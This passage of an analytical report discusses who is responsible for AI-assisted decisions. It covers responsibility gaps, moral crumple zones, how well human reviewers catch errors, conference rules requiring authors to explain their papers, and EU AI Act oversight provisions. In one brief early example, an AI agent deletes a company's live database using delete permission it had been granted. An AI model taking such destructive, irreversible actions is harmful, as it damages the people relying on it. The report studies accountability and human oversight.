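In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer couldn't predict it, the commander didn't choose it, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Medsker and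 Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, extend the worry to AI agents, because they act faster than people can intervene and no single party controls the chain of causes behind their actions.

The best reply to Matthias's responsibility gap is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Medsker and Virmani make this point themselves. When an agent deletes a company's live database, it can do so because a person gave it permission to delete things. That person may not be able to foresee the particular mistake, but can foresee that there will be mistakes and can answer for taking that risk. Maximilian Kiener goes further, arguing that harms involving AI usually leave us with too many responsible parties. The gap may be real for freak results, but wrongly refused loans are an ordinary, foreseeable result of automating refusals.

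In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who is wrongly blamed when a largely automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. A manager who must sign 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and would be easy to blame in the same way.

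Some people near a failure do have control, though. The judge in Esquel had full authority to read and rewrite part IV of his judgment. If we excuse everyone who signs, we also excuse carelessness, so it matters how much time, information and authority the person had.

### The recruiter who never chose the standard

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter at a firm that has trained a system on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". She receives a ranked shortlist, which she can override at any point, and the firm can name her as the person who approved each decision. But the shortlist presents a debatable question about whom to hire as a finished ranking, and she has never considered what "high performer" means in those records or whether it is what the firm should be looking for.

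Walton calls this an *answerability gap*. Many people are close enough to the decision to take the blame, but none of them exercised judgement over the standard that determined it. In this report's terms, it is a gap in ownership, since the firm can still ask the recruiter for reasons and she could probably give some. Walton doesn't think that is enough, because people can defend a standard they merely inherited. In Walton's view, somebody must have faced the choice of standard and made it.

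He lists five points that need such judgement: the purpose of the system, the standards for its output, the checking of each output, the decision to act on it, and the final form that goes out under somebody's name. People can settle the purpose and the standards in advance, but the other three need fresh judgement in every case. A doctor who has a model draft her clinical notes can meet this requirement at all five points. Her profession set the standards, and she adopted them by joining it. She compares each draft with what happened in the consultation, and nothing enters the record until she signs it.

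Walton also thinks that blame for an unexamined standard runs "downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person, whom the firm can dismiss without changing the system. This is plausible, but he argues for it without data on whom firms dismiss.

Walton's account may demand too much. Hardly anyone chose the standards they work by, and the loan officer didn't choose the 40% limit. Walton answers that this was always a failing, and that AI makes it easier to fall into and harder to see. He distinguishes the doctor, who adopted her profession's standards, from the firm, which bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit. But the recruiter also joined her firm knowing roughly how it hired, and many doctors have never questioned the layout of a clinical note. The difference between adopting a standard and inheriting it seems to depend on whether the person reflected on it, which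 nobody else can observe.

Walton's argument is harder to defend in one of his examples, where a system sorts customers' support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Nobody disputes the definition it uses, but Walton still calls the operator's part in the decision hollow. It isn't clear what anyone has lost. The missing judgement matters much more where people could reasonably disagree about the standard, as in hiring and lending.

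### Whether it would matter if the model had reasoned

The same problem can arise with a human adviser. A credit analyst with twenty years' experience might study the file, reason impeccably and recommend a refusal, which the manager signs unread. The manager still hasn't judged the recommendation, and if the applicant asks him why he refused her, "my analyst is very good" is no answer. But if a model produced the recommendation by a process nobody would call reasoning, and the manager checked the figures, the rule and whether the rule fits the case, he would own a well-founded decision.

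Ownership therefore depends on what the manager did with the reasons, wherever they came from. Horwitz and Walton both disclose that they used language models to help draft their texts. Walton also says he checked every claim and quotation against primary sources. If he did, he owns his argument in the sense he defends, though a reader can't tell from the prose whether he checked.

How the adviser works affects how much the manager should check. If the analyst has been right about the last 500 ordinary applications, the manager can reasonably look less closely at the next ordinary one. He then owns the decision to rely on her, which is different from owning her reasons. How she works matters more for an unusual application, because an adviser who reasons from the facts will probably handle it better than one who has relied on a shortcut. Evidence about whether a model reasons can therefore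 help the manager decide when to trust it, but he is still responsible for the decision.

The analyst also shares responsibility for the decision. She answers for her advice, and the lender can discipline her for bad advice, while the manager answers for acting on it. A model that replaces her can't take on her share, so the people who built, chose or used the model have more to answer for.

The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that before language models, anything that could reason could also be held responsible, so nobody had cause to separate the two. People tested for responsibility by asking for reasons, which models can now give. The post accepts that models reason but denies that this makes them responsible for anything. One commenter replies that a model can't make amends or pay a penalty, and doesn't persist as one coherent thing. He compares it to a person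 who is not competent to take part in legal proceedings.

Their conclusion seems right for present systems, but the ability to reason and the ability to be held responsible were already separate. A bright nine-year-old can reason well, but courts won't hold her to a contract. Courts do hold companies responsible, although it is debatable whether a company does any reasoning beyond that of its staff. The commenter's objections might not apply to every future machine, since a developer could give one a permanent record of its actions and a fund to pay claims from. Walton replies that even a machine that could answer for its own conduct would not be answering for the person who used it.

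This is a reason not to base human responsibility on the machine's shortcomings. Horwitz says that people remain responsible because language models have no agency and often only match patterns. If better evidence convinced him that a model reasoned, his argument would lose a premise. A firm might then think it had an excuse, but the comparison with the analyst shows that the firm would still be responsible.

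### How well people review

Many organisations and laws rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. As a result, the policies give false assurance and can make a faulty system easier to adopt because a person appears to be in charge. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

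In the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from an algorithm. Recruiters with a better algorithm put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. This fits Walton's claim that a good track record gradually weakens the habit of checking.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Pairs tended to do well when the person was better at the task than the system, and badly when the system was better. In much of this research the systems gave predictions instead of written arguments, but Shaw and Nave's participants also deferred to a chatbot's written answers.

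A reviewer can make matters worse. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The manager notices a fifth of the mistakes and corrects those 10, but he also overrules 2% of the 950 sound recommendations, which adds 19 new mistakes. The lender ends up with 59 signed decisions that are wrong, whereas following the model would have produced 50 wrong decisions.

Besides an accurate decision, the applicant may want a reviewer she can question. But a lender that offers the manager's signature as a safeguard should know how many errors he finds and how many he adds. It can measure this by slipping applications with known answers into his pile.

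### Reasons written before reading

A signature is weak evidence of judgement because a manager is about as likely to sign without exercising judgement as after exercising it. The lender could instead have the manager read the application and write down his own decision and reasons before opening the model's recommendation, so that he can't copy the model's reasons.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2021 paper, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI system, including having them commit to an answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a lender that uses them should expect complaints.

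The method takes up time that the model was supposed to save, but the lender could apply it to a random sample of cases. The lender could also use the notes to see how often the recommendation changed the manager's mind, and whether his revised decisions were better. The manager could still write "affordability" in every box or get his first opinion from another chatbot. Even so, a dated note would have given Colombia's Constitutional Court something to check besides the judge's word.

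### Thirty minutes on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for its 2027 edition meant to show whether authors understand their papers. The programme committee's main reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

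The committee had three specific worries. One was volume. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027, too many to discuss properly. It also expected more mediocre papers, because authors from outside the field wouldn't know its standards and hold weak work back. Lastly, it feared talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. The 99 members debated the changes at length, voted on them, and describe them as experiments:

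- Each person may be an author of at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names. All authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents. The committee says that authors should be willing to stand behind their work, and that names help it find reviewers without conflicts of interest.
- Every submission is public. This discourages half-finished drafts and lets reviewers use language models on a paper without breaching confidentiality.
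- Authors must supply a video explaining the paper.
- Authors, reviewers and committee members may all use language models. Authors must disclose any substantive use, though not minor copy-editing. Reviewers must also say how they used AI, and remain responsible for their reviews.

Authors had until 2 November 2026 to submit a paper and until 16 November to upload the video. STOC's instructions say the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. An author must give the talk and be visible, but may use AI to help with the slides and editing. Authors can't use the video to introduce new claims, correct an error or supply a missing proof. Production quality doesn't count, and only the people evaluating the paper will see the recording.

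The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers needn't watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This seems to conflict with the committee's statement that it still mainly evaluates the paper. Authors can ask the chair for an exception to any rule, which may matter to people who find speaking on camera difficult.

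The rules don't cover who or what found the proof. An author who got it from a model and then studied it until she could explain every step should pass, and on the account of ownership given here she deserves to. The video's weakness is that nobody can interrupt it. An author could read out a script written by a model, and a reviewer would be in much the same position as someone watching a seller's demonstration. The video is still worth something, because talking for half an hour about a proof one doesn't understand is probably harder than signing a form, but I expect ten minutes of live questions to reveal more.

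The rules didn't keep the number of papers within the expected range. STOC's public list has 1,665, about twice the usual total, though there might have been more without the limit of five.

### Asking the author

Other venues rely more on declarations. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announce that a conference on fairness and accountability in computing will drop its ban on generated text, provided authors disclose its use and remain fully responsible for the work. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, point out that ticking a box under such a policy records that an author has accepted responsibility, but isn't evidence that she understands the paper well enough to answer for it.

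In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, invited authors to discuss ten papers that were due for rejection without review. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that he discussed seven of the papers with their authors. For one paper, the authors answered every question. For three, they could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details, and for the other three they couldn't answer basic questions. Two authors who had failed in conversation later sent written answers, which an AI detector classed as entirely generated.

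Shah had picked papers that were already heading for rejection, so his results don't show how common the problem is. They do show that an author can own a paper and still be wrong, because the paper whose author answered everything had a major error in one of its main conclusions. The author understood the paper well enough to acknowledge the mistake, and the journal allowed a corrected version.

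The exercise took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers. Payan, Shah and colleagues therefore built a system that generates an exam from a paper and grades the author's answers. The questions cover, for example, why a design choice was appropriate or under what conditions a method would fail. They tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would beat a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time (AUC 0.90). One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own.

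That is impressive for a 15-minute test, but it makes many mistakes. 机器之心 gives the lowest error rate as about 20%. Suppose the exam misjudges 20% of authors who understand their papers and 20% of those who don't, and that 100 of 1,000 authors don't. It would fail 80 of those 100, but also 180 of the 900 who do, so about 69% of the people who failed would understand their papers. Payan and colleagues say that a poor result shouldn't by itself establish misconduct. An author who has studied a generated paper for a week may also be harder to catch than somebody facing an unfamiliar one.

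The journal will use the system anyway. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, some submissions will go to full review only after their authors take such an interview.

A lender could question its manager in a similar way. Since nobody remembers every file, it should let him see the application, but not the generated recommendation. It could then ask why he refused the loan, what counted in the applicant's favour and which change would have led him to approve it. As with Turing's test, good answers would show that he can judge the case, but he may not have done so before signing. Payan and colleagues accept the same limit for their exam. A note written before signing would help show that he had judged the case by then.

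### A route to challenge the decision

The applicant knows things that the lender doesn't, such as that she paid off the car last week. A useful challenge lets her tell someone who didn't sign the refusal and has the authority to reverse it. The lender also learns how often its refusals are upheld on review, but that figure will miss many errors because people who receive a plausible letter may never complain. If a model drafts the reply to the complaint, the applicant may get another fluent letter without any further judgement of her case.

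The European Union's AI Act requires parts of these practices for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that select job applicants.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The system's provider | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
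| Article 26 | The organisation using it | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority; logs kept for at least six months; notice to people about whom it makes or helps make decisions |
| Article 86 | The organisation using it | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone |

All three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date for systems built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The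 postponed obligations include Articles 14 and 26.

It is less clear whether Article 86 has to wait too. It belongs to a separate chapter on enforcement, so an applicant could argue that her right to an explanation already applies. A lender might answer that a right concerning high-risk systems means little before the rules for those systems take effect.

The delay has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes only provided more time. Medsker and Virmani see the delay as a retreat, and note that the EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

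Even in full force, these articles would leave much of the problem unsolved. Walton observes that Article 14 ensures the ability to oversee a system, which a manager can have without using. Article 26 requires a competent overseer but doesn't require a record of what he thought. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation but not to a new decision.

European data protection law already offers her stronger protection. If a decision with significant effects rests solely on automated processing, she can generally demand that a person intervene, and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. If a lender's manager signs whatever the model recommends, the lender's refusals may therefore count as automated despite his signature.
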